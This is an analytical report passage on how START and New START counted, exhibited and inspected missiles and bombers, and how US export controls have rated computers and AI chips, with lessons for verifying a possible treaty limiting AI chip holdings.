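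The United States had 189 bombers equipped for cruise missiles, and START attributed 1,968 warheads to them. This fits 150 bombers at 10 warheads each and 39 at 12. The older B-52G was equipped for 12 cruise missiles, while some of the newer B-52Hs were equipped for 20, so any B-52H above the first 150 bombers would have counted as 20. Counting 39 B-52Gs above the first 150, instead of 39 B-52Hs, would have lowered the total by 312 warheads.

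As under SALT II, if one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range cruise missiles, the others counted the same way unless they were visibly different. The United States wanted 95 B-1 bombers to count as one warhead each. In letters reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, it agreed that these aircraft would have a bulkhead in the bomb bay that left no room for a long-range cruise missile. It also promised to cover most of the attachment points for external missiles by a process equivalent to welding, and not to keep equipment for moving the bulkhead at the bases.

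### Downloading

A country could put fewer warheads on a missile than START attributed to it, but this did not lower its official total. To lower the total, it had to "download" the missile, which meant reducing both the number of warheads it carried and the number attributed to it. START allowed this only for existing missile types and only up to 1,250 warheads at any one time.

The danger was that a country could remove warheads, store them and later put them back much faster than it could build new missiles. Most of the detailed rules seem designed to limit this:

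- Apart from the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18, each side could download only two types, by no more than 500 warheads in all and no more than four per missile.
- Land-based missiles of one type but with different numbers could not share a base, and submarine missiles of one type but with different numbers could not be based on the same ocean.
- If a country removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and fit a new one. For the Minuteman III, it had to do this after any reduction.
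- If a country downloaded a type other than the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18, it could not give a new type of the same kind, land-based or submarine, a higher number than the downloaded one.

For example, the United States could have lowered the count from eight warheads to four on only 125 of its 384 Trident I missiles. Cutting all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of the 1,250-warhead allowance.

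The Soviet Union had already used most of its allowance. In 1987 the two sides had attributed seven warheads to the SS-N-18. In late 1990 Soviet officials said they had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the seven-warhead platforms. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave a written assurance that the new front ends could not carry more. The United States accepted the lower number but charged the four warheads removed from each missile to the Soviet allowance. For 224 missiles this came to 896 warheads, which left 354 for other types.

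The treaty did not define a platform, so each country could decide what to destroy under the platform rule. The treaty also had no measures for verifying the destruction. The strict limit of 1,250 was probably a more important protection than this rule.

### Why the attributed numbers became misleading

START's numbers were reasonable estimates in 1990 but became less accurate as the two countries reduced their forces, partly because warheads were counted until the owner destroyed the missile or bomber. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997), Ukraine still had 1,226 attributed warheads in January 1997, although it had sent all its real ones to Russia.

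The United States also removed many more warheads from its missiles than START's downloading rules recognised. In the treaty's last data exchange, in July 2009, the United States was attributed over 5,900 warheads, but Pifer puts the number actually deployed at about 2,200. Russia was attributed almost 3,900 and had perhaps 2,600 to 2,700 deployed. The official totals made the American force look about 50% larger than the Russian one, when it was probably smaller.

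The overcount was not necessarily a fault, because each total reflected what the missiles could carry if their owner put the removed warheads back. But it made START's numbers a poor basis for much lower limits.

### Counting the warheads actually loaded

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed START's replacement, New START, in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. For missiles, it replaced START's warhead number for each type with a count of the warheads each missile actually carried.

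The main reason for the change of rule was the Trident II. START had attributed eight warheads to each missile, but by 2010 most carried fewer, and the US Navy varied the number from missile to missile. Pifer expected the United States to keep up to 336 Tridents. At eight warheads each, fewer than 200 would have used up New START's limit of 1,550. The negotiators could have agreed on a lower number, such as four, but if they had kept START's ban on exceeding the attributed number, the Navy could not have put five warheads on one missile and three on another.

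New START also lacked START's definition of a new type of missile, which had prevented Russia from adding warheads to a single-warhead missile. Because New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, Russia could put several on a missile like the RS-24 as long as its total stayed within the limit.

For bombers, the two sides kept a fixed number of one warhead each. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on board its bombers, so counting actual loads would have given a total close to zero. Pifer calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary". Fifty B-52s, each equipped for 20 cruise missiles, would have counted as 50 warheads but could have delivered 1,000.

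Critics emphasized this. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* argued that the real number of deployed warheads could be well above 1,550 and that START's limits on the number of warheads per missile had disappeared. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* questioned whether the treaty required any real reduction and objected to the claim that it cut warheads by about a third. A 2002 treaty had set a target range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, and 1,550 is 30 per cent below the top of that range but only 9 per cent below the bottom. The criticism of the bomber rule was arithmetically correct, but it mattered less if one accepted the old American argument that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack.

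### Inspections and the end of the treaty

Counting actual loads required more from inspectors. Under START, inspectors who looked inside a missile only had to confirm that it carried no more re-entry vehicles than the number attributed to its type. A missile that counted as eight could carry five. Under New START, the exact number on every missile mattered, so the treaty allowed more inspections to check it.

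Inspectors could still check only a sample. Suppose a country has 50 missiles and has put an undeclared warhead on five of them. Inspectors who open one missile at random have a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation, and after ten such inspections the chance is about 65 per cent. They would probably catch large-scale cheating and miss a warhead added to a single missile, but that risk was tolerable because one extra warhead among 1,550 made no military difference.

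New START was less intrusive than START in other respects. American monitors no longer stayed permanently at Russia's missile factory in Votkinsk, and each side had to leave test data unencrypted for no more than five missile flights a year. Under START, the two sides had needed such data partly to tell new missile types from old ones.

Both countries met the limits by February 2018. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to Schneider (2023). By then, inspections had been suspended for more than two years, at first because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) notes that the text allowed an extension of no more than five years. The two governments had used the full five years in 2021, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

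Both sides still had missiles with room for more warheads. In 2010 Pifer estimated that the United States could increase its deployed warheads from 1,550 to perhaps more than 3,000 within months, and regarded this ability as useful insurance against Russian cheating. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimated that Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles and bombers after the treaty expired, which might increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent.

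## Exhibitions of weapon types and exchanges of data on holdings, 1990 to 2026

START assigned a number of warheads to each missile type. These numbers were useful only if inspectors could recognise the types and knew how many missiles of each type the other side had. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to exhibit a missile of every type to each other, and to exchange regular lists of what they held and where. A chip treaty would need similar exhibitions and lists for chips.

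### How a START exhibition worked

The State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required each side to exhibit its existing types within 45 days after the treaty entered into force, unless it had already done so under a separate agreement on early exhibitions.

Countries exhibited new types of missile later, after declaring them. Under the State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, a country had to give 48 hours' notice before the first prototype left the factory, and state its length, diameter, launch weight and calculated throw-weight. It had to declare the new type within five days after the twentieth test flight, or earlier if it was about to deploy the missile. The declaration set a place and date for an exhibition 15 to 30 days later.

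The host chose the site. The visitors, normally no more than ten inspectors, gave 72 hours' notice of their arrival. According to the State Department's *Procedures for Confirming the Dimensions of ICBMs and SLBMs*, they usually saw the assembled missile outside its launch canister, the first stage by itself, and the canister, which could be empty.

Some older types were exceptions. The Soviet Union could show the SS-13, the missile at the centre of the SS-25 dispute, in two pieces. American inspectors gained the right to measure the missile whose size and weight Moscow had kept secret in the 1980s, but only its length and diameter. The dispute had been about throw-weight, and START provided for weighing a missile only in special cases.

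At the exhibition, an escort from the host country pointed out where the host had taken its own measurements, and the inspectors measured at the same places. This prevented arguments about where a rocket stage begins and ends. The inspectors could check the length and diameter of the first stage and of the whole missile, and the diameter of any upper stage that was wider or narrower than the first. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, inspectors at military bases later measured at the same points.

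A measurement within 3 per cent of the declared figure was acceptable. That tolerance was large compared with the differences that defined a new type, some of which were only 5 per cent. Suppose a country declares an old first stage at 7.40 metres and a new one at 7.03, which is 5 per cent shorter. The new stage could actually be 7.24 metres long, only 2 per cent shorter than the old one, and still pass. The treaty's joint commission could agree on special procedures for measuring this length, which might have solved the problem. A chip treaty would need a measurement tolerance much smaller than the difference that makes a chip a new type.

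Warheads were not on display. Inspectors could look at them only in a separate kind of inspection at a missile or submarine base, where the host could cover them. Under the annexes reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors had 15 minutes to check, from up to five metres away, that there were no more covered shapes than the number attributed to the type. A host that said one of the objects was not a re-entry vehicle had to prove it.

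An inspector and an escort signed each measurement as soon as they had taken it, and the signed figures went into the inspection report. Inspectors could not use cameras, but the host took three photographs of each exhibited item at their request. Any questions the inspectors still had at the end also went into the report.

An exhibition gave inspectors a reliable description for recognising a missile later. The missile's warhead number came from the treaty's agreed data or, for new types, its formula. For a chip, the equivalent description would include photographs, the module's dimensions and markings, and the identifier that software reads from the chip. Engineers could test the chip's speed at the same exhibition.

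### Telling two versions of a bomber apart

Recognition mattered even more for bombers, because a bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted for many more warheads than one of the same type that was not. START therefore required each side to exhibit the different versions and show that inspectors could tell them apart. Inspectors could look for and measure the declared differences, but they could not enter unrelated parts of the aircraft, and the host could cover anything unrelated to those differences.

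Showing one aircraft of each version proves that the two designs differ, but not that every aircraft matches its design. According to the text published by Equipo Nizkor, the treaty therefore required a one-time exhibition of every training bomber and every bomber converted to non-nuclear or other uses. If a country tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile on a bomber type that had never carried one, it had to show the other side 30 per cent of that type's remaining bombers at each base. During later visits to some bases, the inspection team's leader could also choose a bomber and have the escort remove one of its pylons (the fittings that hold weapons under an aircraft), presumably to check the attachment points underneath.

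Chip makers often sell fast and slow versions of the same design. Labels alone would not be enough to tell them apart, because a workshop can change a label in seconds. New START had a stricter test for bombers. Nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of one type had to differ in function as well as appearance, and the differences had to be visible to satellites or inspectors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A slower chip might pass a similar test if its maker had permanently disabled some of its circuits and inspectors could confirm the change.

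### The exhibitions of 2011 and 2019

The United States and Russia held four exhibitions in the first months of New START. According to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), American officials saw the RS-24 for the first time in March 2011, when Russia exhibited the missile and its mobile launcher. The exhibition gave the United States a description of the missile but did not settle whether it had been a new type under START. That question no longer affected the totals under New START's counting rule.

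The American exhibition of the B-1B bomber had a more direct effect. It showed that converted B-1Bs could no longer use nuclear weapons, and afterwards the aircraft stopped counting towards the treaty's limits. The exhibition alone was not enough, because a bomber type stopped counting completely only when its owner had converted or eliminated the last nuclear-equipped one, and a special statement added further checks for the B-1B. The United States also exhibited the B-2A bomber and a submarine equipped with cruise missiles.

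In November 2019 Russia's defence ministry announced that it had shown American inspectors the Avangard, a vehicle that a modified SS-19 missile releases at high altitude and that then glides towards its target. New START's definition of a re-entry vehicle covered any part of a missile's front section that could survive re-entry and was designed to deliver a weapon. The Avangard fits this definition, although the negotiators had written the treaty's rules for ordinary re-entry vehicles, which mostly fall. By exhibiting the Avangard, Russia in effect accepted that the treaty applied to it. The inspectors could count it without knowing how well it manoeuvred, and they presumably learned little about that.

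### What each side declared, and how often

Under the CFE Treaty, each country sent all the others a full declaration every December of its holdings as of the following 1 January. The declaration listed the tanks, guns and other limited equipment in each military unit, down to brigade or regiment level, and where the unit was based. Between declarations, a country had to report within five days if a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more.

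START required each side to update its data on holdings every six months, by missile type and base. Each side had to report most changes in between, including accidental losses, within five days. When it moved a missile that was not on a launcher between facilities, it had 48 hours after the move ended to report the dates, the two facilities and the means of transport. Every February, each side forecast how many missiles and bombers of each type it would have deployed at the end of the year.

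Missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count than missiles in silos. Satellites could watch a silo, but a missile on a truck could move between bases, so an inspector might count it twice or miss an extra one. START therefore required each of these missiles to have a unique identifier, which the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines as a production number that is never repeated. The owner applied it using its own technology. For new missiles stored in canisters, the owner put one number on the canister and another on the first stage inside, and declared which numbers belonged together. Existing missiles needed a number only on the canister.

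| | CFE | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full declaration | once a year | every six months | every six months |
| Main breakdown | unit and place | type and base | type and base, with warheads on each deployed missile |
| Items with unique identifiers | none | missiles for mobile launchers | all long-range missiles and heavy bombers |

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, New START extended the identifiers to all the missiles and heavy bombers it limited. The United States and Russia exchanged over 2,300 notifications in the treaty's first 15 months, or about five a day.

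When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it said it would keep to the treaty's limits and continue to announce missile tests, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. But it stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States stopped in return. Inspections had stopped in 2020, so the last official totals were each side's own declarations, which the other could check only by satellite.

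### Testing a declaration by sampling

Under START, each side's inspectors had 120 days to check the other's first declaration and could visit every declared base in that time. After that, each side could make 15 visits a year to check the updates, with no more than two at any one facility.

The timing was meant to make it hard to hide things. Inspectors announced their arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the base they wanted to see only after landing, between four and 24 hours later. Within an hour of that choice, the host had to stop missiles, and any container big enough to hold one, from leaving the base. It usually had to get the team there within nine hours. On arrival, an escort told the inspectors how many items of each type were present, and they had 24 hours to check. The State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists five 30-metre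 measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones among the standard equipment for an American team.

Suppose a country has 60 bases and holds more missiles than it declared at four of them. Inspectors visit 15 different bases in a year, chosen at random. The chance that they miss all four is

(45/60) × (44/59) × (43/58) × (42/57) = 0.31,

so they have a 69 per cent chance of visiting at least one.

| Bases with undeclared missiles | Chance of visiting at least one in a year |
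|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 92% |

If only one base has extra missiles, any single visit would probably miss it, but the chance that at least one visit reaches it rises to 76 per cent over five years. A government planning to cheat for a long time would have to consider that risk.

The calculation assumes that inspectors notice the extra missiles when they visit the right base, and that the missiles stay there. It also covers only declared bases. START had separate inspections for some other sites, but the parties relied on spies and satellites to find missiles hidden in unknown warehouses.

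### What a chip inventory would contain

An inventory of AI chips could follow the same pattern. In this invented extract, the Oak is again rated at 16,000 TPP and the Fern at 6,000.

| Site | Operator | Model | Installed | In storage | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North campus | cloud company | Oak | 12,000 | 300 | 196.8 million |
| North campus | cloud company | Fern | 40,000 | 1,000 | 246 million |
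| Harbour warehouse | distributor | Fern | 0 | 5,000 | 30 million |

Each line would have a supporting list of the chips' unique identifiers. The storage column matters because owners can install spare chips within days. A separate list would cover chips in transit, as START's notices did for missiles.

Several researchers have proposed registries that would supply much of the data needed on AI chip holdings. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, combined with inspections of a random sample. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that the US government keep a registry of exported chips and check at random whether the buyers still had them. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would go further by putting chips in monitored facilities.

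A registry of American exports could not simply become a treaty inventory, because it would not cover chips that China makes and uses at home. It would also start with new sales, so it would omit the millions of chips already in use. START had a similar problem with existing missiles and accepted a weaker form of identification for them.

Identifiers would let inspectors check a large data centre without counting every chip. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips at a site but has 11,000. If inspectors read the numbers on 30 chips chosen at random from the whole building, the chance that all 30 are on the declared list is (10/11)³⁰, or about 6 per cent, so they have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one undeclared chip. If the owner has only 100 extra chips, inspectors need to read about 300 numbers for a similar chance.

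This fails if the owner can copy numbers. If the 1,000 extra chips carry the same numbers as 1,000 declared ones, inspectors will notice only if their sample includes two chips with the same number. The chance of finding such a pair in a sample of 30 chips is less than 1 per cent, and inspectors would need to read about 290 chips to have an even chance of finding one.

One remedy is to record which server each chip is in. A copied number would then turn up in the wrong place, and the chance of detection with 30 chips would return to 94 per cent. But the owner would have to update the list whenever a technician swapped a part. Another remedy is to use chips that prove their identity with a secret key built in at the factory, as the H100 can. Inspectors would then have to run a program on the owner's machines. This program would be much shorter than a speed test, but many owners would resist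 it.

A number printed on a chip could be hard to read, since the chip is usually under a large heat sink inside a server. START allowed a copy of the number on the outside of a missile or canister if the original was hard to see. A chip's number could similarly be copied onto a label on the front of the server, but inspectors would need to open a few servers to check that the right chips were inside.

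### Why chips are harder to declare than missiles

START's inspections relied on the size of missiles. Inspectors could ignore any container with a length, width or height below 97 per cent of the missile's. At factories that made missiles for mobile launchers, foreign monitors watched the gates around the clock. The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* let them confirm the number and type of missiles that came out. Each factory had one main gate for anything large enough to be a missile and no more than two other road exits. It could have four more doors for staff, none wider than a metre, which is too narrow for a missile but wide enough for a worker carrying a bag of valuable chips.

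Installed chips are less portable than this suggests. Nvidia's own eight-H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so moving 1,000 chips means moving 125 servers, or about 16 tonnes. An owner could still do that with a lorry or two in the day or so between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. The empty racks and unused power cables would be suspicious, but they would not show how many chips had gone. Removing boxed chips from a warehouse would leave even less evidence.

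The best place to count chips is therefore probably the factory, as it was for mobile missiles. Few plants can make advanced chips or assemble them with their memory, and a monitor could record each chip's identifier before it was sold. China would have to admit monitors to its plants, and so would Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments might not be parties to the treaty.

There are also far more AI chips to count than missiles. The United States had 1,672 long-range missiles on its START list in 1990, while the world has an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If owners replaced only 2 per cent of those chips a year (an invented figure), they would make more than 1,100 replacements a day, compared with about five notifications a day under New START. A chip treaty would have to let owners report ordinary replacements in batches, perhaps monthly, and require quick notices only for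 large shipments. An owner could then have some undeclared chips for a few weeks, which would matter little if the batches were small compared with the national limit.

Chips are harder than missiles to assign to one country. Armed forces owned the missiles that START limited, and the treaty barred both sides from basing them abroad, so each missile belonged on one country's list. An American company may own chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent them to a Chinese customer. A chip treaty would have to specify whether such chips count towards the total of the owner's country, the country where they are located or the user's country. If each party applied its own rule, both might leave them out. Counting by location would be easiest for inspectors, but it would let a country use more computing power than its limit allows by renting chips abroad.

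Finally, chip owners have commercial secrets as well as military ones. START let either side publish the data from September 1990 but kept exact coordinates and site plans confidential, and New START's detailed lists were also secret. Cloud companies would worry less about the public than about a foreign government passing the details to their competitors. To get round this, each government could hand over its full inventory in encrypted form, with a separate key for every site, and reveal a key only after inspectors had chosen that site. The other entries would stay secret, and the government could not alter the chosen entry because the other side would already have the encrypted copy. The two sides would still have to disclose their national totals, and inspectors would need a way to check that the encrypted entries added up to them.

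## How US export controls have rated computers and AI chips, 1991 to 2026

An inventory of chips can be added up only if every model on it has a rating. Computing hardware has been rated longest under export controls, which since 1991 have used formulas to turn a machine's specifications into one number. If that number is above a limit, the seller needs a government licence to export the machine to certain countries. The United States has used three main formulas, the latest of which is total processing performance (TPP).

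### Composite theoretical performance, 1991

The first formula came from CoCom, the committee in which the United States and its Cold War allies agreed on which exports to deny the Soviet bloc. It rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The seller started with the peak speed of each processor and multiplied it by a factor for the length of the numbers it worked on:

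factor = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96).

The factor was 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. A processor that did 100 million operations per second therefore had a CTP of 100 if the operations were 64-bit and 67 if they were 32-bit.

The next step was to combine the processors' ratings. The fastest processor counted in full, and any others that shared its memory counted at 75 per cent, so a machine with four processors of 100 MTOPS was rated at 325. If the processors had separate memories and fast links between them, the 2nd to the 32nd counted at 75 per cent, the 33rd to the 64th at 60, the 65th to the 256th at 45, and the rest at 30. A thousand such processors of 100 MTOPS each were therefore rated at about 35,300 MTOPS instead of 100,000. Slow links reduced the figure further.

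The discounts presumably reflected the time that processors spend waiting for each other. TPP has no such discounts, so 1,000 H100s count for 1,000 times as much as one. This makes the total much simpler to calculate, but it overrates a large stock of badly connected chips.

Sellers did these calculations themselves. Intel and IBM published tables with a figure for each model, so customers could look up a processor or server instead of working through the formula. In effect, the tables were per-type ratings written by the manufacturers.

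### Why the limits kept rising

In 1991 the US government treated any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as a supercomputer. It raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. From 1996 it set separate limits for a group of countries that included China and Russia, requiring licences above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. By January 2002 the limit for these countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1996 limit for military buyers.

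The limits rose because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and students, by surrounding it with tanks and boasting that the US government had classed it as a weapon. Controlling a computer that anyone could buy in a shop took a lot of work and added very little security.

In 2000 the General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, called the system ineffective because a buyer could link many computers that were each below the limit. By this argument, the limits achieved little at any level, because they applied to single machines and did not cap a country's total computing power.

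A treaty that capped each side's total would not have this weakness, and the cap would not have to rise just because chips got faster. But the treaty would still need a minimum speed below which a chip did not count. Unless the parties raised that minimum, laptops would eventually exceed it and inspectors would have to count them.

### Adjusted peak performance, 2006

CoCom's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls. In December 2005 it agreed on a simpler formula, which the United States adopted the following April:

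adjusted peak performance = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … ,

where R is a processor's peak speed on numbers of 64 bits or more, in TFLOP/s, and W is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

A machine with 100 ordinary processors of 0.05 TFLOP/s each scores 100 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 WT, which was twice the first limit of 0.75. With vector processors of the same speed, it would score 4.5. The weights presumably made a rough allowance for vector machines getting closer to their peak speed on scientific problems. They also made the score depend on how a processor was classified, so a borderline design's score could triple if it was classed as a vector processor.

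This limit also rose, to 29 WT by 2018 and later to 70. It still applies to ordinary computers, but it is nearly useless for AI chips because it ignores operations on short numbers. The table shows how much one operation on numbers of each length counts under the three formulas, relative to a 64-bit operation and without the vector weights.

| Bits | CTP (1991) | Adjusted peak performance (2006) | TPP (2023) |
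|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

The H100 does about 34 TFLOP/s in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Multiplied by the weight of 0.3, that gives about 10 weighted teraflops (WT), far below the limit. A chip that did only 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would score zero, however fast it was.

A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 has the same total processing performance (TPP) at both precisions, but under the 1991 formula its 8-bit score would be two-thirds higher than its 16-bit score. The three formulas differ because each was designed with different uses in mind, the first for a broad mix of computing, the second for scientific simulation, and TPP for AI. Two states that agreed to rate chips by performance would still have to agree on which uses the rating should reflect.

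### The A800, the H800 and the test of 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added entry 3A090 to its control list. The entry covered a chip only if it reached both a score of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second when exchanging data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

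Nvidia's A100 had a TPP score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600, so it was covered. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a link speed of 400. The H800, a later variant of the faster H100, kept the H100's TPP score of 15,824, more than three times the limit, but was legal to sell because its links were slower.

When a rule covers only chips that exceed both of two limits, the maker will cut whichever feature its customers will miss least. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model released in December 2024 that was good enough to alarm much of Silicon Valley.

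### Performance density and the H20

The bureau rewrote the entry in October 2023. It dropped the link speed, so reducing that no longer helped, and introduced performance density, which is

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The density test counts only the area of dies made with modern transistor designs. Without this test, a company could have stayed below a limit on total processing performance (TPP) by selling customers a larger number of small, efficient chips.

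The strictest class covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second class was for data-centre chips with a density below 5.92 that met either of these conditions:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The table applies both tests to five Nvidia chips. The densities assume a die area of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800, and 814 for the others.

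| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Covered in 2022 | Covered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | would not have been | no |

Nvidia responded to the new test with the H20. The chip's TPP was 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the limit of 2,400, and its density was below 3.2. It used the same large die as the H100 with most of the arithmetic speed removed. The idle silicon still counted as area, which kept the density low. A chip of the same speed on a die of 400 square millimetres would have had a density of 5.92 and been in the strictest class.

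Nvidia did the same with a gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090. Its TPP of about 5,285 was above the 4,800 limit that applied even to consumer cards. The version for China, the 4090 D, had fewer working cores and a TPP of about 4,707, which was 2 per cent below the limit.

Companies that designed chips just under the published limit were following the rules, and a chip far below it is worth less to customers. But the H20 was a disappointment for Washington because the formula left out memory. The H20 could move 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A chatbot's speed in producing text depends heavily on memory, so the H20 could match or beat the H100 at that work despite having 15 per cent of its TPP.

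In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need a licence after all, as would any chip that matched its memory or link speeds. The formula did not change. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell. In July the government said it would grant licences.

A treaty that limits the total of all chips' ratings should give designers less reason to aim just below a threshold than export controls that apply one to each chip. If the H20's TPP had been 2,400 instead of 2,368, it would have needed a licence, but under a treaty total it would have counted for only 1.4 per cent more. Designers would still have a reason to improve whatever the rating left out, as Nvidia did with memory.

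### Who classifies a chip

American exporters normally classify their own products. The maker calculates a chip's TPP from its own specifications, decides which entry on the control list applies and takes the legal risk of being wrong. If it is unsure, it can ask the Commerce Department for a formal ruling.

This works badly when the designer wants to hide what the chip is for. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by two researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, reports that Huawei obtained nearly three million chips for its Ascend 910B processor from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, probably by using a company called Sophgo as a front. TSMC had the design files but relied on its customer to say who would use the chips.

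The bureau has since put more of the burden on chip factories and packaging companies, which must presume that certain advanced chips they handle belong in the strictest class. An April 2026 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) refers to three ways of overcoming this presumption, which depend on whether the government has approved or authorised the chip's designer or packager. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these routes, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

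This kind of presumption could be useful in a treaty. If an undocumented chip counted at the highest rating on the list until its owner supplied the details, the owner would have a reason to supply them quickly. Under START's throw-weight rule, by contrast, the owner's figure stood until any dispute over it was resolved.

### The May 2025 guidance on Huawei's chips

In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that met the limits in entry 3A090. Huawei would never have asked the department to classify them. The bureau presumed that Huawei had designed or made the chips with American technology and without the required licence, so anyone who used them, even outside the United States, risked breaking American law.

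The bureau's first announcement went further, stating that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. The bureau soon replaced this with a warning about the risks. China's Commerce Ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company with Ascend chips in Malaysia, for example, could therefore get into trouble with the US for using them or with China for refusing to.

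This guidance is the closest the United States has come to officially rating a rival's chips, but it only placed three models above a limit and did not publish a TPP for any of them. That is enough for an export control, because it makes no legal difference how far a chip exceeds the limit. A treaty that counted chips toward a total would need the actual TPP figures, and Huawei or the Chinese government would have to accept them.

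The American think tank CNAS estimated that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 Nvidia H200s in 2026. It averaged two forecasts, converting the chips by TPP. One forecast was 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and the other was 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 910Ds. CNAS assumed a 910D would be about as fast as an H100. These figures imply that it counted a 910C as about 0.76 of an H200. At that rate, the first forecast equals about 227,000 H200s and the second about 553,000, so the main uncertainty was how many chips Huawei would make.

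### The H200 rule of January 2026

Until January 2026, the government's policy was normally to refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chips also had to be on sale in the United States already. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

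| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP ceiling. AMD could not have designed the chip to fit the ceiling, because it had already been selling it for about a year when the ceiling was set. Officials seem to have chosen the chips first and then set the ceiling to fit them. Washington and Moscow likewise negotiated START's warhead numbers. Two states could easily agree on a formula because of the ratings it produced for the chips they already owned.

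Exporters may send China no more than half of what they have sold to American users. The regulation sets this limit in aggregate TPP, while the bureau's explanation of the rule gives it in units shipped. For a single model the two limits are the same, because every unit has the same rating. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 per cent of them in the United States, which would allow 850,000 for China. Including AMD's chips, it put the total allowed for China at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice its estimate of China's own production for the year.

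To apply, an exporter must state the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, the amount of memory packaged with it, and its peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch. A treaty's data sheet would contain much the same information.

Every shipment then goes to an independent laboratory, which picks a sample and confirms that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory checks this because an exporter, like a state under a treaty cap, has a reason to understate the figures it declares.

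The laboratory must be based in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. It cannot be controlled by a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. A Chinese official would probably not consider such a laboratory independent.

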